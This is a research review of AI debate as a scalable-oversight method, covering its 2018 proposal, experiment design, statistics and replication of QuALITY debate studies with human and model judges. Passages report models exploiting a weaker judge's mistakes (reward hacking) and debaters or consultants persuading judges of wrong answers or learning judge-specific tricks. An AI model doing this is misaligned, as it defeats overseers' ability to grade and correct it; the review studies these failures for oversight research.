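# Replication and generalization failures in AI debate experiments

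## How debate experiments work and what it means for a result to transfer

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is correct. Researchers have tested the idea on short stories, mathematics, computer programs and scientific claims, with conflicting results. Judges did much better after reading a debate in some experiments, but would have done as well or better alone in others.

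### The problem and the 2018 proposal

Developers turn a language model into a useful assistant partly by grading its answers and training it to give answers that earn high grades. This works only when the grader can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a long scientific analysis that the grader cannot follow, training rewards whatever looks right. Scalable oversight is the search for better supervision under these conditions.

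The grader can be a model instead of a human. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe using a previous-generation model to judge the next one as a natural way to develop AI. When they trained a model on mathematics problems against a weaker judge, with no opponent to point out its errors, the model learned to exploit the judge's systematic mistakes, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell.

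In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) of OpenAI proposed debate as a response to the general problem. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations, but can follow each one as it comes up.

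The proposal depends on one assumption, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent that lies against a strong opponent will usually lose, and two agents trained against each other should both settle on honesty. Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question. In their mathematical analogy, a judge limited to quick computations who checks a single agent's answer can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. A debate is short because it follows only one line of argument, but strong opponents choose that line, so the outcome is evidence about the lines they left out.

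The one experiment for which Irving and colleagues reported results used handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they had given the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for better reasoning, because no system of the time could out-argue a person in ordinary language. Many later experiments used the same substitute.

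### One experiment, step by step

Current experiments use language models and roughly resemble the one in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The experimenters start with a question that has one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. They assign each answer to a copy of the same model and tell each copy to persuade the judge that its answer is correct. In each of three rounds, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and chooses an answer. Model judges can favour a debater because of its position on the page, so the experimenters show each model judge the debate a second time with the order reversed. The score is the judge's accuracy, meaning the share of questions the judge answers correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

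Debate experiments are meant to help with questions nobody can check, but marking the judge's choices requires an answer key. Experimenters therefore choose questions that they can mark but the judge cannot answer reliably. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the general method, known as sandwiching, which measures how close a non-expert with help from an AI system comes to an expert's performance. For a question about a story, the expert is somebody who has read it.

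This design differs from the 2018 game in two ways. First, Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their answers, even the same answer, whereas most experiments assign them, so one debater must always defend something false. Second, the 2018 argument is about agents that have trained against each other until neither can improve, but most experiments only prompt an existing model to debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore treat accuracy with prompted models as a proxy for how useful debate would be in training. This proxy can mislead in either direction, because debate may show no gain when the honest debater argues badly, or a gain when the dishonest one does.

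The word "debate" also names a different procedure, usually called "multi-agent debate", in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. It has no separate judge, and no model is assigned an answer to defend. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this procedure with a plain majority vote among five models that never saw one another's answers. For one small model, the average score over seven benchmarks was 72.1% for a single copy, 73.8% for the best discussion format and 76.9% for the plain vote. This result counts against discussion as a way of improving answers, but it is only weak evidence about whether an argument between opponents helps a weaker judge, which is the question here. From this point on, "debate" means only the judged kind.

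### Baselines, gaps and ratings

A judge's accuracy after a debate is meaningful only in comparison with a baseline. The simplest is the direct-answer baseline, in which the same judge, or a similar one, answers the question with no debate and no adviser. This catches cases where the judge already knew the answer, for example because the judge is a model whose training data included the text.

The other common baseline is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. One adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions. In the original form, assigned consultancy, a coin flip decides whether the adviser defends the correct answer or the wrong one. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a person deals with one expert who may be misleading them. Because the two cases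 are equally likely, accuracy is the average of how often the judge accepts a correct answer and how often the judge rejects a wrong one. A judge who believes nine advisers in ten, whatever they argue, gets 90% on the first and 10% on the second, and scores 50% overall. Credulous judges therefore make consultancy easy to beat, which is one reason some later papers use open consultancy, where the adviser picks the answer.

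The debate advantage is the judge's score after debate minus the score under one of these baselines, and its size depends a good deal on which baseline is used. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, model judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% when answering directly. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60%. The advantage over direct answering was 28 points for both kinds of judge, but the advantage over consultancy was 22 points for models and 10 for people.

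Those judges faced an information gap, meaning the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not. The stories came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset used in most of the early experiments. In a reasoning gap, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters are more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses abstract visual puzzles to create such a gap. One debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5%.

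Success across one gap may not carry over to the other. When debaters can read a story that is hidden from the judge, they can help by quoting it, and in many experiments software confirms that the quotations are genuine. A mathematics problem has no hidden text to quote, so the judge has to work out whether an argument is sound. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asks, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

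Some papers also rate the debaters themselves, with the Elo system familiar from chess. Each debater gets a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one beats the other:

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Under the Elo system, a debater is expected to win 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, 64% with a 100-point lead, and 91% with a 400-point lead. A debater wins by persuading the judge, so computing the ratings doesn't require an answer key. Khan and colleagues also calculated separate ratings for each debater when it defended correct answers and when it defended wrong ones. The difference between the two shows how much arguing for the correct answer helps. Elo ratings do not transfer well between judges, however. When the same team gave identical debates to three judges, each judge's decisions produced different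 ratings.

### A worked example

Suppose a team tests a judge on 100 questions under each of three conditions, using different questions for each. The judge gets 60% right alone, 65% with consultancy and 75% with debate. These figures are invented but realistic.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy minus direct answer | +5 points | −8 to +18 |
| Debate minus direct answer | +15 points | +2 to +28 |
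| Debate minus consultancy | +10 points | −3 to +23 |

The 15 points measure what the judge gained from hearing the debaters, and the 10 points what the judge gained from hearing two opponents instead of one adviser. These gains are easy to confuse. If the judge had scored 80% alone, the team could still report a 10-point advantage over consultancy, even though the debate had made the judge 5 points less accurate than with no help.

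The intervals come from standard formulas, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out for AI evaluations. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4.8 points for consultancy and 4.3 for debate. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(4.8² + 4.3²), or about 6.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 12.6 points either side of the 10-point difference, so the data are compatible with a large benefit from debate or a slight harm.

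If debate's true advantage over consultancy were exactly 10 points and many teams ran this same experiment, only about a third would get a statistically significant result, and roughly one in sixteen would find debate no better than consultancy. One team could easily measure 16 points and report a gain while another measured 4 and reported a null result, purely by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a team would need around 325 questions per condition.

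Sample sizes in real studies are often closer to 100 than to 325. Michael and colleagues compared 154 debates with 96 consultancies and found a 10-point advantage for debate (84% against 74%, p = 0.04). Kenton and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 questions for each of their nine tasks.

The margin of error depends partly on the experiment's design. If the judge sees the same questions in both conditions, hard questions lower both scores, and much of the noise cancels when the scores are compared. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores would narrow the interval to between +1 and +19, making the same 10-point difference significant. This design is easy to use with model judges, because a fresh copy has no memory of the last debate, but a person cannot judge the same question afresh. Grouped questions widen the margin, because several questions about one story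 are not independent tests. Miller found that accounting for such groups in real evaluations multiplied the standard error by between 1.1 and about 3.

### Replication and generalization

Khan and colleagues found that debate had a 28-point advantage over the direct-answer baseline, which is far too large to be due to chance. Later teams using other tasks found little or no advantage. Whether their results contradict the earlier one depends on which parts of the original experiment they repeated.

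*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) defines replicability as consistent results across studies that ask the same question with similar methods and new data. Generalizability is how far a result applies in other contexts or populations. A replication of a debate experiment would repeat the same design, with the same models, prompts and rules, on new questions from the same dataset. A test of generalization would change the dataset, the debater model, the judge or the protocol.

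Most disagreements in this literature are about generalization. Kenton and colleagues (2024) report different conclusions from Khan and colleagues, but the two teams agree on the part of Kenton's study that is closest to a replication. Kenton's team reused the earlier setup and prompts where they could, hid the text from the judge, and again found that debate beat direct answering. Their results were mixed on questions with no hidden text, but they had also changed the debaters and judges, so it is hard to attribute the difference to any one cause. Elasky and colleagues do not try to fully reconcile the earlier results because the protocols, tasks and judges all differ. Their own study used another protocol, in which one model proposed an answer and a second, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,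 but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also used a different baseline, measuring each judge's accuracy before and after the debate instead of testing a separate group.

Telling a replication from a test of generalization takes some judgment, since no study repeats another exactly. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) suggest calling a study a replication, however different its procedure, if a contrary result would lower one's confidence in the original claim. One of their examples is Otto Loewi's experiment on frog hearts, which showed that nerves send signals chemically. Loewi and other scientists later failed to repeat it. The original finding was right, but nobody had thought to record the season. Loewi had first used winter frogs, and much later it emerged that the effect is far harder to see in summer frogs.

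By that test, a null result on mathematics counts against the earlier finding only if that finding is read broadly, as showing that debate lets weak judges supervise stronger systems. The 2018 proposal needs this broad claim. The null result does not affect the narrower claim that debate helps a judge get evidence from a text the judge cannot read.

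## Human debates on reading comprehension, from no gain in 2022 to a gain in 2023

A group at New York University has run three experiments in which people argued over questions about short stories. All three used QuALITY, and Samuel Bowman worked on all of them. In the two 2022 experiments, reading the arguments did not make judges more accurate. In the 2023 experiment, debate beat the baseline by 10 points. For that experiment, the group hid the story from the judges and switched to a different baseline, and both changes make a gain easier to find. Part of the gain may also have come from the group learning to run better debates.

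### One argument for each side

A QuALITY story is about 5,000 words and takes around 20 minutes to read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked whether people without that much time could answer hard questions about a story using two opposing arguments. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers, who read each story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three short extracts. Each time a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

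The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to skim or search the whole story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the writers' extracts, and some saw the story, the extracts and the arguments. Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question twice. The accuracy figures below cover three groups of questions, divided by which earlier readers had found the wrong answer tempting.

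| What the judge saw | Tempting to hurried and careful readers | Tempting to hurried readers only | Tempting to careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and extracts | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, extracts and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Judges who saw the full debate were 1 to 5 points more accurate than judges who only skimmed the story, the direct-answer baseline. The extracts account for all of that gain, since adding the arguments to them lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. The published data cover 1,472 questions, so chance is very unlikely to have hidden a 10-point benefit.

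Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments did not help the judges because the two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the other's mistakes. Mistrust may also have contributed, since 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Judges who reported reading the extracts were more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Time pressure is a fairly weak explanation, because limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy in pilots, and the median judge who saw the arguments finished in 57 seconds.

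In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) called the result a very slight sign that debate is hard to use in practice. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who had both worked on debate at OpenAI, replied that the debates were probably too short. Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, and said that a failure there would be significant. In her own debates about a short story, Barnes had found that people often could not defend an impression because they could not say what in the text had given it to them. She still guessed that a lack of depth was the main limitation in this case.

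### Adding a rebuttal

The group tested that idea within months in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hiring professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also took more care with the judges, keeping the best 16 of the 32 freelancers they tried out and giving them up to five minutes for each judgment. Each judge answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. In the comparison condition, judges had the story and the extracts but no arguments.

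Judges could also abstain. The first payment scheme made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure of the answer, and a later one raised the threshold to 75%. These are the results after the rebuttals, with the last column leaving out abstentions:

| Payment scheme | Arguments shown? | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
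| Abstain below 60% | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Abstain below 75% | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Abstain below 75% | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy under either scheme. The rebuttals also did not help. Under the first scheme, judges who saw arguments got 72.8% right before reading the rebuttals and 72.2% after.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the questions were the reason debate produced no gain. Some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a writer could make a fair case for either answer. Poor writing does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals for quality, the average was above 7 out of 10, and 85% to 90% of the rebuttals clearly answered the opposing argument. Bowman remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task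 in what he called a "time-limited, discussion-limited setting."

### Live debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues removed both limits in 2023. Their judges saw only the passages of the story that debaters chose to quote, and could take as long as they liked. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Having researchers take part is a weakness, because they knew what the study was testing.

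Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. They then took turns, with up to 750 characters of argument per turn, of which 250 could be verified quotations. Before each new round, the judge could ask questions and gave each answer a probability, which the debaters could see. The judge decided when to end the debate. The study compared debate with assigned consultancy, in which the adviser had twice the space.

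The scoring rule rewarded judges for being accurate, honest about their uncertainty, and quick:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. A judge who continues twice and finishes with 90% on the correct answer scores −0.25, but one who finishes with 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.42. Scores counted towards a leaderboard and did not affect pay.

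Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates (95% interval roughly 78% to 90%) and 74% of 96 consultancies (65% to 83%). The interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 points, so debate's true advantage could be very large or close to zero. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so judges in consultancy would have scored better on average by declaring 50% at the start and stopping.

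The debates and consultancies were not fully comparable, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy condition until June, by which time the group of participants had changed. When Michael and colleagues adjusted for which judge made each decision, the difference was still significant, but only just (p = 0.0487). Valentine, a co-author of the paper by Khan and colleagues, reported an unpublished check in which GPT-4 judged the same human transcripts and was also more accurate on the debates than on the consultancies. This makes it less likely that the result depended on a few good human judges, though it cannot correct for any differences in the transcripts.

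The study did not test judges answering alone. However, in 91% of debates the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%, which suggests that a judge alone would have done little better than chance. Khan's human judges scored 60% alone. With either figure as the baseline, debate's advantage over answering alone would be at least 24 points, much larger than its advantage over consultancy.

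### The same design with GPT-4 debaters

Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant, with human judges and the same rules. Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies.

GPT-4 was not very good at debating. It quoted about a third as much new material per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for humans. It was also unconvincing when arguing for wrong answers, so consultancy misled judges less. Accuracy was 6 points lower than the human results in debate and 6 points higher in consultancy, so the two changes contributed equally to the loss of debate's advantage over consultancy.

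However, this null result is imprecise. The interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +10 points, so it does not rule out an advantage close to the one found with human debaters. The gap between the two advantages, about 12 points, could also be due to chance, so the study cannot establish that human and GPT-4 debaters differ in this respect.

A few months later, Khan and colleagues obtained a different result with a similar model. In their first trial with human judges, which used GPT-4 without selecting the best arguments, debate beat consultancy across 567 judgments on 32 questions. But they used different prompts, different judges and a different number of rounds, and they did not yet limit the length of arguments, so debates may have contained more information than consultancies. Together, the two results suggest that the model's limits do not fully explain GPT-4's failure in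 the earlier study.

### What changed between the studies

The 2022 and 2023 experiments differed in almost every part of their design.

| | One turn, 2022 | Two turns, 2022 | Live debate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Only passages the debaters quoted |
| Rounds | One | Two | As many as the judge wanted |
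| Could the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes, after every round |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced student debaters |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | The same people as the debaters |
| Debaters' incentive | Cash for each judge persuaded, more for a wrong answer | Same, with higher rates | Leaderboard based on the judge's final probability |
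| Judges' incentive | Cash for each correct answer | Cash depending on accuracy and confidence | Leaderboard, with a penalty for each extra round |
| Feedback | Results for judges after each question and for writers after each batch | Same | Results after each debate, plus group review sessions |
| Baseline | Story alone, or story with extracts | Story with extracts | Assigned consultancy |

Michael and colleagues suspected that three of the changes had helped: hiding the story, letting the debate continue as long as the judge wanted, and letting the judge ask questions. No published experiment has started from the 2022 design and made these changes one at a time. Later studies offer only indirect evidence, mostly from debates between models.

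Experiments with model judges count against the number of rounds as the explanation for the change between 2022 and 2023. When Khan and colleagues varied the length of debates from one round to six, model judges were most accurate after one or two. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), model judges did equally well on one-turn and two-turn debates, with debaters trained separately for each. People may need more rounds than models do. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong in 2023, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Open-ended debates may also give debaters more reason not to lie, because the other side can always reply again. Nobody has tested this directly, but Khan's debates had a fixed length of three rounds and still produced a large gain.

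The judge's questions probably mattered little. Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without them, and human judges were equally accurate in both. In pilots, Michael's team found that debates without questions were confusing and often ended too soon, but the debaters in those pilots decided when to stop.

The effect of practice is harder to assess. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said the student debaters came in for several hours a week over several months. The regular review sessions dealt mostly with consultancy and with judging AI debaters, so they may have helped the consultancy baseline as much as debate. In the first 2022 study, judges improved by about 4 points with practice, whether or not they saw arguments. Skilled human debaters cannot be essential, since Khan's debaters were all models, though those models may have argued better than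 the freelance writers in the 2022 studies.

The only incentive varied was the payment for abstaining, and changing it did not make the arguments useful. The 2022 bonuses may have made the problem worse by paying more for successfully defending a wrong answer, but this is speculation because no study has compared bonus schemes for debaters.

A better explanation for the different results is that the 2023 experiment hid the story from judges. In 2022, judges could get about 70% of the questions right by skimming the story, so the arguments had less room to improve their accuracy, and a judge who mistrusted the arguments could go back to the text. Judges in 2023 had no source besides the arguments. Khan's experiment also hid the story, and the advantage over direct answering was again large.

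But a hidden story cannot explain all of the difference in results, because the studies also measured different things. Parrish and colleagues measured how much arguments help a judge who already has the relevant extracts, while Michael and colleagues measured how much a second, opposing expert helps a judge who would otherwise hear from only one. Both results could be right, because two opponents may choose better evidence between them than one adviser does, even if their commentary on it is useless or harmful.

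Khan and colleagues found that a model judge was much more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also saw their arguments. Of the human judges who replied to their survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. If people respond as the model did, a baseline that showed judges only extracts, as in the 2022 study, might have matched or beaten debate in the 2023 study too.

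The obvious next experiment is to keep the story hidden and have some human judges read only the quotations from a debate. This would be slow with human debaters, since Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results.

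## Whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate

Debate is meant for supervising systems that will argue better than today's models, so judges must stay accurate as debaters improve. If training debaters to win mainly makes them more convincing when they argue for wrong answers, debate will fail on those systems. In 2023 and 2024, researchers tested this four times with questions from the QuALITY dataset, without letting the judge read the stories the questions were about. The first test found no clear rise in judge accuracy as debaters became more skilled. The other three found that accuracy rose with skill, but in one of them it rose just as much when the model argued without an opponent.

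### What has to improve

Each team gave its debaters Elo ratings. It then had each debater argue against a copy of itself and measured the judge's accuracy. In a match between copies, the judge is right exactly when the copy defending the correct answer wins, so the Elo formula gives

judge's accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − C)/400))

where C is the debater's rating when it defends correct answers and W is its rating when it defends wrong ones. Only the difference matters. If the correct side leads by 200 points, the judge scores 76%. Training that adds 100 points to both ratings produces a debater that wins many more matches and a judge who is no more accurate. Accuracy rises only if the training helps the honest side more.

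### A flat result, then a rising one

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training Claude 2 to debate by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. Earlier debaters at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents, so each of these debaters made a single opening statement without seeing the other side's. A debater earned a larger reward the more strongly the judge preferred its answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

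Training and best-of-N sampling each raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and combining them raised the ratings further. But on 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' ratings. Training the judge had a larger effect, raising its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%, averaged over all the debaters. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% despite training on the same questions, so training the judge increased debate's advantage over direct answering from about 6 points to about 11.

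Radhakrishnan thought the flat result probably reflected the limits of current models and was unsure that it should count much against debate. The result could also be partly noise, because with 500 questions the margin of error on each accuracy score is nearly 4 points either way. The test could easily have missed a small rise.

A few months later, Khan and colleagues varied skill without any training. They built 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude, using two methods to improve the arguments:

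- In best-of-N, the debater writes up to 32 versions of an argument. A second model, which has not read the story, sees each version next to a dummy reply that merely asserts the other answer. It keeps the version that makes it most confident in the debater's answer.
- In critique-and-refinement, a critic that has read the story writes up to 16 critiques of the argument. Another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument in response.

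GPT-4-Turbo chose the arguments and also judged the debates, so the debaters were in effect trying out their arguments on the judge in advance.

The persuasiveness ratings came from a tournament on 291 questions, and the accuracy scores came from debates between copies of the same debater on 400 other questions. Ratings and accuracy were strongly correlated. Debaters were more persuasive when defending correct answers, and this difference was larger for better debaters, as the formula requires. The trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates. The headline scores of 76% for model judges and 88% for human judges, each 28 points above direct answering, come from one debater near the top of the scale, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. They measure the gain from debate at that skill level, not how accuracy changes with persuasiveness.

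The evidence for a trend is weaker with human judges. Khan's team showed them debates by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16, and the judges were less accurate than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 models. But their accuracy was very similar for the two weaker debaters, even though model judges had rated those debaters 139 points apart. In the GPT-4 experiments, human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%, from the first trial, which had no selection of arguments, to the last, which used best-of-16. Each experiment used new questions, which could hide a small trend. Still, using a better model seems to have improved human judges' accuracy more than selecting its best arguments did.

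### What the opponent contributes

When a single consultant advised the judge, Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend, and judges were less accurate with more persuasive consultants. They suggested that their models, whose training had rewarded honesty, already argued well for correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness improved their arguments for wrong answers more.

Some of this decline is simple arithmetic. A consultant wins whenever the judge accepts its answer, and in assigned consultancy half of those answers are wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of them overall. Even if that includes every correct answer, it must also include 80% of the wrong ones, so the judge's accuracy cannot be higher than 60%. For any win rate w above 50%,

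highest possible accuracy = 150% − w

Debates between copies of a model don't have this limit, because exactly one copy wins each debate and the average win rate is always 50%. A judge that tends to agree with whoever is speaking will therefore make consultancy look worse as consultants improve, even if the consultants are no more deceptive.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael of New York University dealt with this problem in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They noted that Khan's judge had agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Their own judge, also GPT-4-Turbo, sided with consultants 72% of the time at first, so they fine-tuned it on human judges' decisions from earlier experiments. They also split assigned consultancy into three baselines, which differ from debate in progressively fewer ways. The accuracy scores below are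 averages over several stages of the debaters' training.

| Protocol | What the judge sees | What the change from the row above isolates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser arguing for one answer | – | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | An adviser for each answer, in separate sessions, with the two scores averaged | Hearing the evidence for both answers, and cancelling any general tendency to agree | 72% |
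| Double consultancy | Both advisers' arguments together | Comparing the arguments directly | 75% |
| Debate | Arguments from two debaters who trained against an opponent and can reply | Having an opponent | 77% |

Debate had a 9-point advantage over single consultancy, of which 7 points came from letting the judge see a case for each answer and only 2 from having an opponent.

Those 2 points could come from the replies or from the training. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with one-turn debates, in which nobody can reply. The judge then sees the same format in debate and double consultancy, and only the models' training differs. Judges were equally accurate under the two protocols at the start of training. In the second half of training, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was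 not significant. Judges were no more accurate with two-turn debates than with one-turn debates, so the replies seem to have added little, and most of the benefit of an opponent probably came during training.

### How much accuracy the training bought

The debaters in this experiment were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Arnesen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters from earlier studies, then had it debate copies of itself. At each turn, one debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Each speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer, averaged across endings if the speech led to more than one.

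The team then used a form of direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two responses. The standard method only uses which response was better. Theirs also used the size of the difference, training the debater to prefer the first speech with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If the judge ended up 80% confident after one speech and 60% after the other, the target was about an 80% preference for the first. This stage of training did not use the correct answers to the questions.

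By the end of training, the debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, equivalent to a gain of about 270 Elo points. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions was 4 percentage points higher (p < 10⁻⁶). One debate per question before and after training could not produce a p-value that small, so the calculation presumably pools debates from several stages. Accuracy rose both on questions the starting model tended to get right and on those it tended to get wrong.

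Consultants also became more persuasive with training. The judge accepted 36% of their answers at the start and about 50% at the end, but its accuracy did not change significantly. The arithmetic limit cannot explain this, because an accuracy above 85% was still possible.

A gain of 4 percentage points in accuracy is small for such a large improvement in skill. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, for example, the correct side's lead grew by only about 40 Elo points. A debater that improved by 270 Elo points overall would have gained roughly 290 when defending correct answers and 250 when defending wrong ones. Nearly everything it learned was equally useful for arguing either side.

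In an earlier preliminary experiment by the same group, the opponent made no visible difference. The experiment used one-turn debates and 16 debaters, combining four versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral with four best-of-N settings. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill, but it rose almost identically in double consultancy, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.38). However, only one of the four models had been through preference training, so most of the debaters had never trained against an opponent. The later experiment is a better test of whether training against an opponent matters.

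### Three ways to make a better debater

Researchers varied debaters' skill by changing the model, sampling more arguments, or training the debaters. There is no reason to expect these methods to have the same effect on judges' accuracy.

A better model reads the story more carefully, which should favour the honest side, because the story often contains a passage that settles the question and a weak debater may miss it. In the study by Khan and colleagues, poor use of evidence by the correct debater contributed to 67% of human judges' errors after debates. The choice of model also affected ratings more than either method of improving the arguments did. Arnesen and colleagues considered the direction of the trend ambiguous among Khan's strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4. Much of the overall trend may therefore reflect the difference between weak and strong models.

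Sampling can only select from arguments the model could already write, and the result depends on which model does the selecting. When Khan's team replaced the selecting model with GPT-4-Base, so that it no longer matched the judge, accuracy fell and its relationship with skill weakened. (They reused the old ratings, though the change may have altered the debaters' skill.) Selection could also favour the dishonest side, because drafts for the wrong answer varied more in how convincing they were, which left more to gain from discarding the worst ones. For GPT-4-Turbo, the benefit of sampling levelled off after 16 samples.

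Training can teach a model good habits, or tricks that work only on one judge. Arnesen's debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training. The consultants quoted 70% less, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first. When GPT-4o judged the same models, with no special training as a judge, its win rates had a correlation with the original judge's of 0.98 for the debaters but 0.51 for the consultants. Some of what the consultants learned therefore probably worked only on the judge they trained with.

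Quotation might also explain why judge accuracy did not rise in the first test. Radhakrishnan found that the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training. In both Khan's and Arnesen's experiments, better debaters used more quotations, and quotations helped Khan's model judge more than arguments did. Judges may have become more accurate simply because they saw more of the story. Researchers could test this by giving debaters of different skill the same quota of quotations and checking whether better debaters still make judges more accurate.

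The format of Radhakrishnan's debates is a less likely explanation, since Arnesen and colleagues found that judge accuracy also rose in one-turn debates. The questions may have mattered more. Radhakrishnan's judge could answer 67% of them correctly without seeing any arguments, compared with 48% for Khan's judge, so better debaters had less room to help.

### A small replication and an untested generalization

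Fleming used code published by Khan's team to run a small version of the experiment, reported in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*. GPT-4 Turbo played every role, and each condition had 40 questions. The experiment took about four hours and cost around $60.

The judge was right 82.5% of the time after a debate, 40% when answering directly and 85% after reading the story. Debate's advantage over direct answering was 42.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 62 if we treat the samples as independent. This is good evidence that the large gain on QuALITY was not due to chance.

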